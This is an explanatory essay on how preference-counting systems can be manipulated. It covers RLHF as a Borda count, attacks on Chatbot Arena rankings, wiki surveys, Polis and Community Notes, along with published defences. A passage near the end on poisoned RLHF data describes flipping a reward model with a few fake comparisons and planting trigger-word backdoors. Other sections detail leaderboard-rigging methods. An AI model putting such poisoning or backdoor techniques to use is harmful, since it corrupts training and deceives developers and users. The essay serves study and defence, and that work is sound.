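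Paying people is another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction and related schemes, which use payments to elicit truthful opinions when nobody can check them directly. Such payments may help with careless labellers, but a campaign group that wants to change how a chatbot behaves can treat the lost payments as a cost of the attack.

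### Standard RLHF as a Borda count

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's answers without recording who gave them. Traits that differ between people, such as religion or income, affect the answers but do not appear in the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that under these conditions the reward model ranks replies as a Borda count would.

This is because winning a comparison works like earning a Borda point. In the five-person vote, each person compares every reply with its three rivals, so each reply appears in 15 comparisons. A wins 13, B wins 12, C wins 5 and D wins none. These totals equal their Borda points, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons ranks the replies in the same order. The lie from the earlier example therefore works here too. If one of B's supporters claims to prefer C and D to A, A's wins fall to 11 and B comes first.

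Borda count also gives too little weight to very strong preferences. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model underweighted the wishes of a minority of low-income students who strongly wanted to hear about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid. Such a group can't show how strongly it feels by answering honestly, but it can lower the scores of replies that compete with its favourite by lying about them.

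Wojtowicz and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, proving that standard RLHF is strategyproof if labellers always pick the reply they prefer, with no randomness in their answers. In their model, users bring the chatbot the same pairs of replies that labellers saw in training, and the chatbot chooses between the two with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. On average, each person does as well as they would if the chatbot picked a labeller at random for each question and copied that labeller's choice. B's supporter would now be worse off for lying, because the chatbot would sometimes have to choose between A and D and would pick D more often.

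A real chatbot can choose from very many replies, and training pushes it towards those with the highest scores. B's supporter can rank A below D, and the chatbot may still never give D. The Borda result is therefore probably the better guide to the incentives labellers face today. Even in the more favourable model, someone who wavers between two replies gains by hiding their doubts and always picking the one they slightly prefer.

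### Asking one question at a time

Organisers can save effort by asking only what they still need to know. *Vote Elicitation* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that this can give people new reasons to lie, because a question may reveal how others have answered.

In one of their examples, three voters, Ines, Jack and Kate, each approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Ines wants only A or only C, with equal probability. Jack wants only C or both B and C, also with equal probability. Kate values A at 1, B at 1/4 and C at 0, and for her an honest vote means approving only A. If all three vote at the same time, voting honestly is her best choice, because approving B as well could keep A from winning.

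Now suppose the organisers ask Ines first. If she approves A, they ask Kate next. If she approves C, they ask Jack, and then Kate only if the result is still open. If they reach Kate last, she can work out that Ines approved C and that Jack approved both B and C. A can no longer win, so Kate also approves B, which forces a tie between B and C. The people who answer last therefore have an unfair advantage over those who answer first.

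Hiding the order does not always help. Organisers who ask about one option at a time may start with A for some people and B for others, depending on what earlier voters said. A participant who knows the procedure can then infer those earlier answers from the first question they are asked. Conitzer and Sandholm solve this by making each person's next question depend only on that person's own previous answers. Other people's answers may determine whether the organisers ask another question, but not which one. If participants learn nothing else, asking in stages then gives them no new reason to lie, though finding the winner may take more questions.

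An interviewing chatbot meets this condition if it responds only to the participant it is talking to. Polis does not, because participants read other people's statements before they vote. A system that selects pairs of replies because earlier labellers disagreed about them also reveals something about those labellers' answers.

### How often lying would work

The theorems prove only that a profitable lie exists in some situation. If such situations are rare, or if participants can't recognise them, organisers might reasonably ignore the problem. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) tested this with real rankings and simulated liars, in groups of 4 to 100 voters. A program asked one voter at a time to compare two options, and after each answer it announced which options could still win under Borda count. Voters lied whenever a lie might help them, could not hurt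 them and did not contradict their earlier answers.

| Source of rankings | Rankings | Options | Average share of answers that were lies | Changed winners, random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 0.3% | Up to 9% |
| T-shirts | 30 | 11 | 0.3% | Up to 16% |
| University courses, 2003 | 146 | 8 | 0.3% | Up to 11% |
| University courses, 2004 | 153 | 7 | 0.5% | Up to 13% |

Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not a big threat. That may be true when a group is choosing a T-shirt, but a process in which a handful of lies can change up to one result in six is a poor basis for a widely used chatbot. Changes were most common when the program chose its questions at random, and rarer when it asked, where possible, only about pairs in which both options could still win, because voters had no safe way to lie about those pairs. The simulation probably understates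 what an organised group could do, since each voter acted alone and took no risks.

Durand (2025) points out in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* that groups can always do at least as much as individuals. In a follow-up, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) measured how often a coalition could change the winner to one that all its members prefer while everyone else voted honestly. He used rankings derived from Netflix film ratings, with 1,000 to 91,880 voters per vote, and ballots that the organisation FairVote had collected from political elections. Each vote had 3 to 11 options.

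Durand also explains the results with a simple model. Each voter holds one common ranking with probability *θ* and a random ranking otherwise. Each standard rule has a threshold for *θ*. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always change the result if *θ* is below the threshold, and almost never if *θ* is above it, so rules with lower thresholds are more resistant.

| Rule | Threshold with 5 options | Threshold with 11 options |
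|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% |
| Runoff between the top two | 9% | 15% |
| Ranked pairs | 14% | 14% |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality (most first places) | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 50% | 75% |

Ranked pairs and Copeland are both Condorcet rules, which elect any option that beats every other one head to head. They differ considerably in how well they resist manipulation, so being a Condorcet rule is not enough to protect a vote.

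The order of the rules by vulnerability on real ballots closely matched the model, with a few exceptions among rules not listed here. On the Netflix rankings, coalitions could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12 percent of votes, whatever the number of options. Borda count was among the most vulnerable rules and became more vulnerable as options were added. Manipulation was possible much less often on the political ballots, but the order of the rules was much the same.

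These rates overstate the practical risk, because Durand allows coalitions of any size and assumes that they coordinate perfectly and know how everyone else will vote. But calculating a successful lie is rarely the obstacle. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* describes fast methods that found the best possible lie for a coalition in many elections. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a similar program for a common way of teaching AI systems by demonstration, and it quickly found what one person should pretend to want.

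The Borda figures are the most worrying for RLHF. With *m* options the threshold is (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1), which is 97 percent for 100 options and rises towards 100 percent as *m* grows. A chatbot can produce far more than 100 replies. The comparison is loose, because labellers judge only a small sample of pairs, but it suggests that manipulation is not rare under Borda, the rule that standard RLHF resembles.

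Instant runoff does best in these studies, and developers could use it to choose from a short list of replies or principles. However, under instant runoff an option can lose because it gained support. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which compared 22 voting systems, also found that instant runoff's advantage seemed to disappear when opinions lay along a single scale. In that case organisers can use the median instead. Durand's results are for large electorates, so they don't address the weakness that Holliday and colleagues found when a voter in a small group knows every ballot.

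### What the theorems leave out

All of these results assume a fixed list of participants. A strategyproof rule stops people from gaining by answering falsely, but they may still gain by opening more accounts. Under random dictatorship, one of B's two supporters in the first example could add five accounts and raise B's chances from 40 to 70 percent without misreporting any preference. The pessimistic median can withstand more extra accounts, but it fails completely once one person controls a majority. In the example with ten labellers, nine extra accounts would give the liar that majority and control over the median of every feature.

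The theorems also take people's preferences as given. If a campaign changes participants' minds before they vote, their answers are still honest, and a strategyproof rule counts the new opinions like any others.

The proofs also do not protect participants from the people who write the questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeller receives a fixed set of comparisons, so labellers cannot pick convenient ones, but the organisers still can. If no pair of replies differs in whether it mentions religion, no way of counting the answers can reveal how much anyone cares about religion.

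## Simulated attacks on pairwise comparisons

Organisers can also protect a process by controlling the questions, because participants who cannot choose what they vote on have trouble targeting particular answers. Salganik and Levy (2012) make this argument for pairwise comparison in *Wiki surveys*. They built All Our Ideas, a website where anyone can set up a survey with one question and many possible answers. Respondents see two answers at a time and choose the better one. They can also add their own answers for later respondents to judge.

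New York City used the site in 2010 and 2011 to collect ideas for a greener city. The survey began with 25 ideas and grew to 269, and 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses. With 269 ideas, any particular idea appears in about one of every 135 random pairs. The average respondent judged 22 pairs, so they would probably never have seen it. Someone who wanted to vote for one idea 50 times would have had to judge about 6,700 pairs, a fifth of the survey's total. If the idea had won half of its other comparisons, those 50 wins would have raised its score on the site from 50 to about 59 out of 100.

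Salganik and Levy rely on this reasoning, but they report no test of it in their main text. Some features of their site also weaken the protection. People can respond as often as they like, and someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence on the published score of someone who votes once. The statistical model they recommend for the final analysis largely removes this advantage, because it estimates each respondent's opinions and then averages across respondents. People can also press "I can't decide" until the idea they want appears.

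The site also shows pairs with few votes more often, so that new ideas can catch up in votes. Suppose a survey has 20 ideas and 100 votes on every pair. The site's formula would put a newly added idea in about 91 percent of the next pairs, compared with 10 percent if the site chose pairs at random. The effect would have been much smaller in New York, where there were fewer votes than possible pairs.

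Research on chatbot rankings shows that an attacker can gain by voting on pairs that don't include the favoured idea, contrary to another assumption in the argument.

### Voting for one chatbot

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks AI models by pairwise comparison. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn all the votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a motive to cheat.

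Huang, Nasr and colleagues (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025) worked with the site's developers to simulate an attack on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker first has to recognise which replies come from the target model. A simple program that looked at which words a reply contained could do this with more than 95 percent accuracy for most models and cost at most $440 to build. The simulated attacker voted for the target whenever it appeared and abstained otherwise.

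The table shows how many votes and interactions an attacker needed to raise the model in last place, 129th, if the attacker always recognised it. Votes are the choices the attacker made in the model's favour. Interactions also include the pairs in which the model did not appear.

| Places gained | Votes for the target | Total interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 208 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 415 | 30,000 |
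| 10 | 645 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 861 | 55,000 |
| 50 | 1,246 | 80,000 |

The attacker needed 60 to 80 interactions for each vote, roughly what random pairing among 129 models implies. So Salganik and Levy were right that direct votes take many interactions when pairs are random. Anonymity gave much less protection. When the attacker recognised the target with only 90 percent accuracy, gaining 50 places took 1,383 votes and 100,000 interactions.

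Models near the top were harder to move. Raising the fifth-placed model to fourth took 322 votes and 18,000 interactions, and raising it to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 interactions. Each new vote changed this model's score less because it already had 47,703 votes, compared with 2,443 for the model in last place.

### Why votes on other pairs count

Suppose people compare three of the earlier replies to the girl's question: A (thinking the decision through), B (her pastor) and C (clinics). A wins 64 of its 100 comparisons with C, and B wins 60 of its 100. Nobody has compared A with B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's estimated strength is 64/36, or 1.78, times C's, and B's is 60/40, or 1.5, times C's, so A ranks above B.

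Now one of B's supporters casts seven votes for C over A. A's strength relative to C falls to 64/43, or 1.49, and B moves into first place, although none of the seven votes involved B.

Direct comparisons between A and B would make their order harder to change. If people had also compared the two 100 times and A had won 52, B's supporter would need 14 votes for C over A, or nine for B over A, so an indirect vote has less effect than a direct one in this example. But with 129 models, an attacker sees more than 60 other pairs for every pair that includes the target.

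Min and colleagues measured the difference with similar data from Chatbot Arena. One simulated attacker voted only when the target model appeared, while another chose the most useful vote on every pair. The results are averaged over target models with a mean starting rank of 92. Min and colleagues count every pair the attacker sees as a vote, so their vote counts correspond to the interactions in the previous table.

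| Pairs the attacker sees | Places gained by voting only on the target | Places gained by voting on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

An attacker who voted on every pair needed 5,000 pairs to raise the target model five places, down from 20,000. Min and colleagues say a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. In another version of their simulation, the attacker raised the target by five or six places even though it never appeared in a new pair. Random pairing alone therefore can't stop someone who is willing to vote on every pair.

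These attackers had the advantage of knowing the past votes and being able to identify every model. When they could not identify the models in half of the pairs, their gain fell from ten places to between four and six. The gain also depended on the target, averaging only about two places for 22 other models, many of them near the top. Even 100,000 honest votes cast during the attack reduced the gain by only about one place.

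Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, repeated the attack on a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding as many as 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by 20 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2 percent of the total. Models scoring just below a cluster of others were the easiest to move, because a small change in score took them past several competitors at once. The number of strategic votes needed grew only in rough proportion to the size of the dataset.

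A ranking with such narrow gaps can be fragile even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found this on Chatbot Arena and on similar sites for images, web design, search and longer conversations.

### Changing the ranking with honest votes

An attacker can also add competitors that help the target, a tactic social choice theorists call strategic nomination. In the earlier five-person Borda count, everyone put A and B in the top two places, and A won by 13 points to 12. Suppose B's supporters add B2, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below it. First place among five replies is worth 4 points, and B now wins by 17 points to 16, even though nobody has misreported a preference. B gains a point from all five people because they all prefer it to B2. A gains a point only from its three supporters,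 because the other two people prefer B2 to A.

Since Bradley–Terry scores tend to rank items as a Borda count would, Fleisig and colleagues expected the same weakness on Chatbot Arena. For each target model, they added up to ten copies of the existing model that helped the target most. This raised some targets by as many as 15 places, though most rose one to seven.

Attackers can also choose the questions. Fleisig and colleagues added comparisons from the language in which the target model did best. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added prompts were in Hungarian. The added votes were real past votes, so a filter for dishonest choices would not catch them. As few as 500 added prompts changed some ranks. A site might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but selecting prompts by less obvious traits, such as whether they called for creativity or mathematics, also produced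 gains of up to 14 places. Combining prompt selection with adding copies raised one model by 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

### Defences

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here *N* is the number of actions the attack needs, *m* is the number the site allows per account, and the three *c* terms are the costs of an account, an action and the program that recognises the target. Without limits, one account is enough and the total is about $440. Suppose the site allows 100 actions per account and an account costs $3, as in the earlier estimate for Community Notes. An attack with 80,000 actions needs 800 accounts, which adds $2,400. Logins raise the price of an account, while tests that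 tell people from bots raise the price of each action. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and its developers were adding logins. They knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Sites can also look for suspicious voting. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each user's choices with those of ordinary users. This detected attackers who voted at random on pairs without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking on those pairs. The site could respond by publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking, so that it can detect votes copied from it. Adding more noise makes attackers easier to detect but also misleads other readers.

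Min and colleagues had similar results. Suspending users who gave the same answer many times in a row removed about 80 percent of the gain for an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, but this defense is less useful against someone who votes on every pair. A statistical test caught one such attacker at first, but mixing in some ordinary votes cut the detection rate to 20 percent and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15 percent. When Min and colleagues deleted every vote against a model that past scores gave more than a 70 percent chance of winning, the target still rose by six or seven places.

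The site could also change how it combines the votes. Fleisig and colleagues adapted a version of Borda count that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In the vote with B2, this rule keeps A ahead by 3.67 points to 3.5, and B's supporters would need three near-copies to win. On the Arena data, the adapted rule cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. There is also some evidence from real elections. Researchers have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination in the Pacific state of Kiribati, which uses ordinary Borda count for some elections. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, which uses the version with fractions.

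A site can publish how large an attack each result would survive, instead of trying to stop every attack. For each pair of models, Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate the number in the claim "X is better than Y, unless more than this number of votes were corrupt". They can set the error rate at, for example, 5 percent, and the guarantee holds even if attackers watch the published numbers and time their attacks accordingly. The number grows with the winner's margin and the amount of data. In simulations where the better model won 60 percent of 8,000 comparisons, the typical claim could survive about 1,360 forged votes, or half as many if the attacker could change existing votes.

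On the real Arena data, clear differences between models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the difference in the closest of the four pairs examined could withstand about 200. When all pairs were checked at once, neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, could be certified as better than the other. An ordinary confidence interval is much less resistant to forged votes. In tests with three pairs of models, 100 forged votes caused it to confirm a false order 40 percent of the time, and 400 did so every time.

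The method uses only the direct comparisons between the two models, so an attacker can't affect a claim by voting on other pairs. But it needs many votes on each pair. New York's 269 ideas form 36,046 pairs, more than the total number of responses. A developer could use the method for a short list of replies or principles, but not for hundreds of statements.

### What carries over to values

These simulations ranked chatbots, which is a different task from voting on values. Most obviously, people voting on values can read the statements, so an attacker who wants to promote "The AI should recommend talking to a pastor" needs no program to recognise it. A survey about values therefore lacks even the little protection that anonymity gave Chatbot Arena.

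Random pairing still limits how often the statement appears, which makes a survey harder to capture than a website where supporters can go straight to a statement and vote for it. This protection comes from choosing the questions at random and doesn't require pairs. If organisers asked people whether they agreed with one random statement at a time, each of 269 statements would appear on average once in 269 questions, half as often as in random pairs. An attacker could still vote against competing statements in either format.

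Surveys about values also tend to be small. If 2 percent of the votes were enough to move an idea up two or three places in New York's survey, as they were for some chatbots, an attacker would have needed about 640 votes. It would take 29 average respondents to cast that many, but one person voting every ten seconds could do it in under two hours. The true number could be quite different, because it depends on how close the scores are and how many votes each idea already has.

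An attacker may also need to gain only two or three places. Collective Constitutional AI kept 95 distinct ideas from the top of its ranking. If a pairwise survey used a similar cutoff, moving a statement from 97th to 95th place would put it into the chatbot's instructions, while moving another from 30th to 10th might change nothing. Statements near the cutoff may have very similar scores, like the chatbots that were easiest to move.

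Defences that target unusual votes are more harmful when the question is about values. An unusual vote on Chatbot Arena may be a mistake or a sign of cheating, but in a survey about abortion it may come from someone in a religious minority. In the earlier example, 75 of 100 judges preferred reply A to reply B. A filter that deletes votes against any option with more than a 70 percent chance of winning would delete all 25 votes for B, and A would appear to have unanimous support.

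Strategic nomination is also a risk for wiki surveys, since any respondent can propose a statement. But open proposals have benefits, and respondents contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas in New York. The city's staff accepted 244 of the 464 ideas respondents submitted, and rejected those they considered duplicates or inappropriate. Similar screening would probably stop B2, but it would let the moderators decide when two values are the same. If the organisers choose the situations in which people compare replies, participants cannot use the trick with Hungarian prompts, but the organisers could.

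### When judgments are numbers

Some surveys ask how much better one option is than another. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method for business and policy decisions, an expert might say that A is three times as good as B, on a scale from 1/9 to 9. Analysts can check whether the answers are consistent. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C. Analysts usually reject a set of answers if its inconsistency score is above 0.1.

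Strada and Kułakowski (2022), in *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method*, tested whether a bribed expert could change the ranking and still pass this check. They wrote two programs to move one option above another by changing as few of the expert's honest answers as possible. On thousands of randomly generated sets of answers, the better program almost always succeeded when the honest answers were reasonably consistent.

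In one example with four options, changing three of the six comparisons moved the worst option to first place. It also lowered the inconsistency score from 0.142, which would have failed the consistency check, to 0.045, which passed easily. Such a check can catch careless people, but a liar who plans all the answers together may look more reliable than an honest participant.

The attacker must know the honest answers and have enough time to calculate the changes, so Strada and Kułakowski recommend keeping outsiders away from the experts and limiting the time for each decision. They also studied one expert at a time, and a single expert would have less influence in a large group. Even in a group, though, people can exaggerate when they give numbers in a way they can't when they simply choose between two options. Suppose nine people say that reply A is 1.2 times as good as B, and a tenth says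 that B is nine times as good as A. The geometric mean of these judgments puts B slightly ahead, although A would win a simple vote by nine to one.

### Poisoned preference data in RLHF

In standard RLHF, the developer usually decides which replies labellers compare, much as a wiki survey does. Getting false comparisons into the training data is called poisoning it. Because the reward model scores each reply by its content, a comparison about one prompt can affect replies to many others. An attacker who wants to change how the chatbot talks about abortion therefore doesn't need to see the girl's question.

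The share of the dataset that attackers control can be a misleading measure of the danger. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, and in 1,000 of them exactly one reply mentions a pastor. Honest labellers prefer the reply without the pastor in 520 of these cases. An attacker can reverse that majority by adding 41 comparisons that favour the pastor, or 0.04 percent of the data. If the honest majority were 600 to 400, the attacker would need 201. A real reward model would also learn from comparisons on related topics, which could weaken the attack or spread its effect.

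Random assignment would make this harder, because a labeller would see such a pair only once in 100 comparisons. An attacker who could also write the prompts would not have to wait for one. Fleisig and colleagues gave their attacker the same advantage by concentrating new comparisons in one language.

Other attackers may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a secret word that makes a model misbehave. Min and colleagues cite a study of backdoor attacks by Rando and Tramèr, *Universal jailbreak backdoors from poisoned human feedback* (2023). Such an attacker doesn't need to win a majority on any question. A developer who compared the model's ordinary replies before and after training might see no change, because the harmful behaviour would appear only when somebody used the trigger.

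## Simulated attacks on rules that reward agreement across groups

In the leaderboards and surveys described so far, a large enough bloc of votes can lift an item no matter who casts them. A bridging rule is meant to remove this advantage by giving little credit to support that comes from only one side, however large that side is. The sides are identified from people's votes, which show who usually disagrees with whom. Brigading should then fail, because a campaign mostly recruits people who already agree with it.

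Polis and Community Notes both reward agreement across groups. Collective Constitutional AI used Polis to choose the public's principles for a chatbot, and X uses Community Notes to decide which fact-checking notes to display. Researchers have published simulated attacks on Community Notes, but apparently none on Polis.

### How Polis combines the groups

Polis sorts participants into two to five opinion groups according to how they vote. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, written by the nonprofit behind Polis, explains how it then scores each statement. It estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares together:

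$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

Here *A* is the number of "agree" votes in group *g*, and *V* is the group's total number of votes on the statement. The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes a neutral starting value of one half.

Suppose 600 secular and 400 religious participants vote on "The AI should recommend talking to a pastor". If 10 percent of the secular group and 90 percent of the religious group agree, the Polis score is about 0.09. A church network then sends 1,000 more supporters, and Polis places them in the religious group. Overall agreement jumps from 42 to 71 percent, but the Polis score rises only to about 0.10 because the religious group was already almost unanimous. A statement that 70 percent of each group supports scores 0.49.

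To match that score, the church network would need nearly 600 accounts that vote like secular participants on everything else but support the pastor. Blocking a statement can take far fewer accounts if Polis places them in a separate group, because the rule is designed to let a small, united group stop a statement that everyone else supports. If 50 accounts formed a third group and all rejected the statement with 70 percent support, its score would fall from 0.49 to about 0.01. If Polis placed the same 50 accounts in the religious group, the score would only fall to 0.43.

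Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups. They applied Polis's method to approval votes from the French presidential election of 2007. The centrist François Bayrou had the most support, at 47 percent, but the method ranked him 11th of 12 because of how it had grouped the voters.

They also tested the effect of missing votes, since Polis participants usually see only some of the statements. The Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the votes were available. When they imitated the way Polis selects statements and kept few votes, its ranking tended to run opposite to the ranking from the complete data. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants cast at most 14 percent of the possible votes on the 275 accepted statements, or about 38 votes each. But the French data covered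 only 12 or 16 candidates, so 14 percent would leave about two votes per voter, and Polis's method normally ignores people with fewer than seven. The test therefore probably exaggerates the problem for a consultation like Collective Constitutional AI. It also doesn't measure the effect of hostile votes.

Other features of Polis affect how easy it is to attack. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, half of which had 332 participants or fewer. As in a wiki survey, participants cannot choose which statement they see next. But the basic version of Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it may count as a new participant. Gelauff excluded two other conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes.

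Early votes may matter more than later ones because Polis tends to show statements that have already won agreement. Under its formula, a statement with ten votes in favor and none against is 121 times as likely to be shown next as an otherwise equal statement with ten votes against and none in favor. A few early opponents could therefore keep a statement away from most participants, and their votes would remain a large share of its total. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have simulated it. A software bug turned off the preference for agreed-on statements between March 2025 and July 2026.

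Suspected attacks are also difficult to investigate afterwards. Polis updates its groups throughout a conversation, starting each calculation from the previous one, but the data it exports contain only the final state. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from these data. An organiser who deletes suspicious accounts and recalculates the groups can't easily tell whether a different result comes from the deletion or from the recalculation.

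The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that people could manipulate the system in several ways, many of which would be trivial to detect in the data. The nonprofit withholds the details to avoid an arms race. It doesn't count a large turnout from one camp as manipulation, because organisers can learn from that camp's views. Secrecy may slow attackers down, but it leaves developers without a public estimate of how many accounts an attack on Polis would take. Collective Constitutional AI doesn't provide one either, because its team recruited a panel.

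### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is easier to study because X publishes both its code and its ratings. Contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then tries to explain every rating with this equation:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- *r̂* is the rating that the algorithm expects user *u* to give note *n*.
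- *μ* is the general level of ratings across the platform.
- *i* with the subscript *u* is the user's leniency, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- *i* with the subscript *n* is the note's helpfulness score.
- The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's slant. It is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm looks for the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. The viewpoints have no preset meaning, but in practice they mostly reflect political orientation. In the basic version, X displays a note if its helpfulness score is above 0.40.

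Suppose a note correcting a post about abortion statistics receives 100 ratings. Ninety come from conservatives with a viewpoint of 0.5, who all find it helpful, and ten come from liberals with a viewpoint of −0.5, who all find it unhelpful. Suppose also that the general level and everyone's leniency are both 0.17, which is about average. Subtracting both from each rating leaves 0.66 for "helpful" (1) and −0.34 for "not helpful" (0). A slant of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.16 fit both groups exactly, since 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66 and 0.16 − 0.5 = −0.34.

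X would therefore not display the note, although 90 percent of raters found it helpful. Adding 900 more conservatives who rated it helpful would leave the score at 0.16. If the same 90 helpful ratings had come equally from both sides, the slant would have been 0 and the score 0.56, well above the threshold. This example leaves out the penalty for extreme values. Including it would change the scores slightly but would not change which note X displays.

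### Faking agreement between opponents

The algorithm infers people's viewpoints only from how they rated other notes, so an account that has rated like a liberal counts as one, whoever controls it. In the example, ten such accounts could raise the note's score to 0.41 by rating it helpful, which 900 additional conservatives could not do.

Selvam and colleagues describe an attack they call synthetic consensus, in which attackers first give their accounts rating histories that imply different viewpoints and then use all of them to support the same note. In a simulation on real rating data, 100 of these accounts received viewpoint scores from −0.4 to 0.4, a range that includes most real users.

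A note's Manipulation Resistance Score is the number of added ratings needed to get it displayed. The simulation estimated this score by repeatedly adding whichever single rating raised the note's helpfulness score the most. The table shows how many notes needed fewer than ten added ratings, among notes up to two weeks old from January 2025.

| Helpfulness score before the attack | With the viewpoints the simulated accounts reached | With the full range of real viewpoints |
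|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues emphasise the 10.7 percent figure for notes in the lower half. That figure depends on attackers being able to imitate the most extreme real users, which the simulated accounts did not manage, so 7.0 percent describes the demonstrated attack better. Notes close to the threshold were the easiest to lift, and many of them may be good, since 88 percent of all notes are still waiting for more ratings. No note that raters had clearly rejected could be lifted with fewer than ten.

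Under this equation, a "not helpful" rating can also raise a note's score. Suppose 70 users with a viewpoint of −0.5 all find a note helpful. Their ratings don't show whether they like it for its quality or its slant, so the algorithm attributes their approval to both, and with X's usual penalties the note scores about 0.28. Then a user with a viewpoint of −1 rates it not helpful. If the slant explained the note's popularity, this user should have liked it even more than the others did. The algorithm therefore attributes less of the approval to slant and more to quality, which raises the score to about 0.33. Selvam and colleagues found that this happens only when the existing raters have very similar views and the new one is more extreme in the same direction. Such cases are rare, but because of them, a filter that checks only for suspicious praise could miss part of an attack.

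### Safeguards and what they cost

Four of the seven researchers behind the attack work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. X therefore had a chance to introduce a defence before publication, but the team also has an interest in presenting the system as repairable.

Their attack targeted only the equation. The real system has further checks, and Selvam and colleagues describe three that bear on the attack. The first looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which makes reusing the same group of accounts risky. The second recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. The third requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but this hardly affects the attack because its accounts already appear to come from both sides.

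In the new defence, population sample filtering, X asks some users to rate a note. Contributors can still rate any note, but X also calculates a score from the requested ratings alone and does not display the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker therefore needs enough accounts for X to ask several of them about the target note. If X asked 1 percent of users, the attack would need 100 times as many accounts, and the estimated cost of manipulating one note would rise from about $30 to about $3,000. Random pairing protects a wiki survey in much the same way.

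The hundredfold increase comes from a simple cost model, and the main text reports no simulated attack on the new filter. A campaign might still pay that much for one important note, but paying it for hundreds would be expensive and would give X more chances to notice.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose changing the equation itself by adding a weight for each user, based on how well their past ratings match the estimated quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint. They point out that the present algorithm treats new users as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate their viewpoint, and that neutral users' ratings influence a note's score the most. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. Simulated coordinated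 attacks also shifted its scores substantially less. An attacker could still earn a high weight by rating honestly for a while, so the change may mostly stop attackers who are careless or in a hurry.

Rewarding people who agree with the final result can also change how honest participants rate. Since September 2022, Community Notes contributors' right to write notes has depended partly on whether their ratings match the outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared the months before and after this change. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between political alignment and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of raters on the minority side also fell, from 42 to 36 percent. They conclude that minority raters began to follow the majority. However, Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, which could also have changed who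 took part and how they rated.

### Suppressing helpful notes

An attacker may want to keep a note hidden instead. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings, distributed across notes and raters much as they are on X. Because the researchers had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

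The simulations included "bad" raters, who usually marked helpful notes as unhelpful but rated other notes honestly. When about 12 percent of raters did this consistently, regardless of a note's slant, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. Each combination of settings was simulated only once, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

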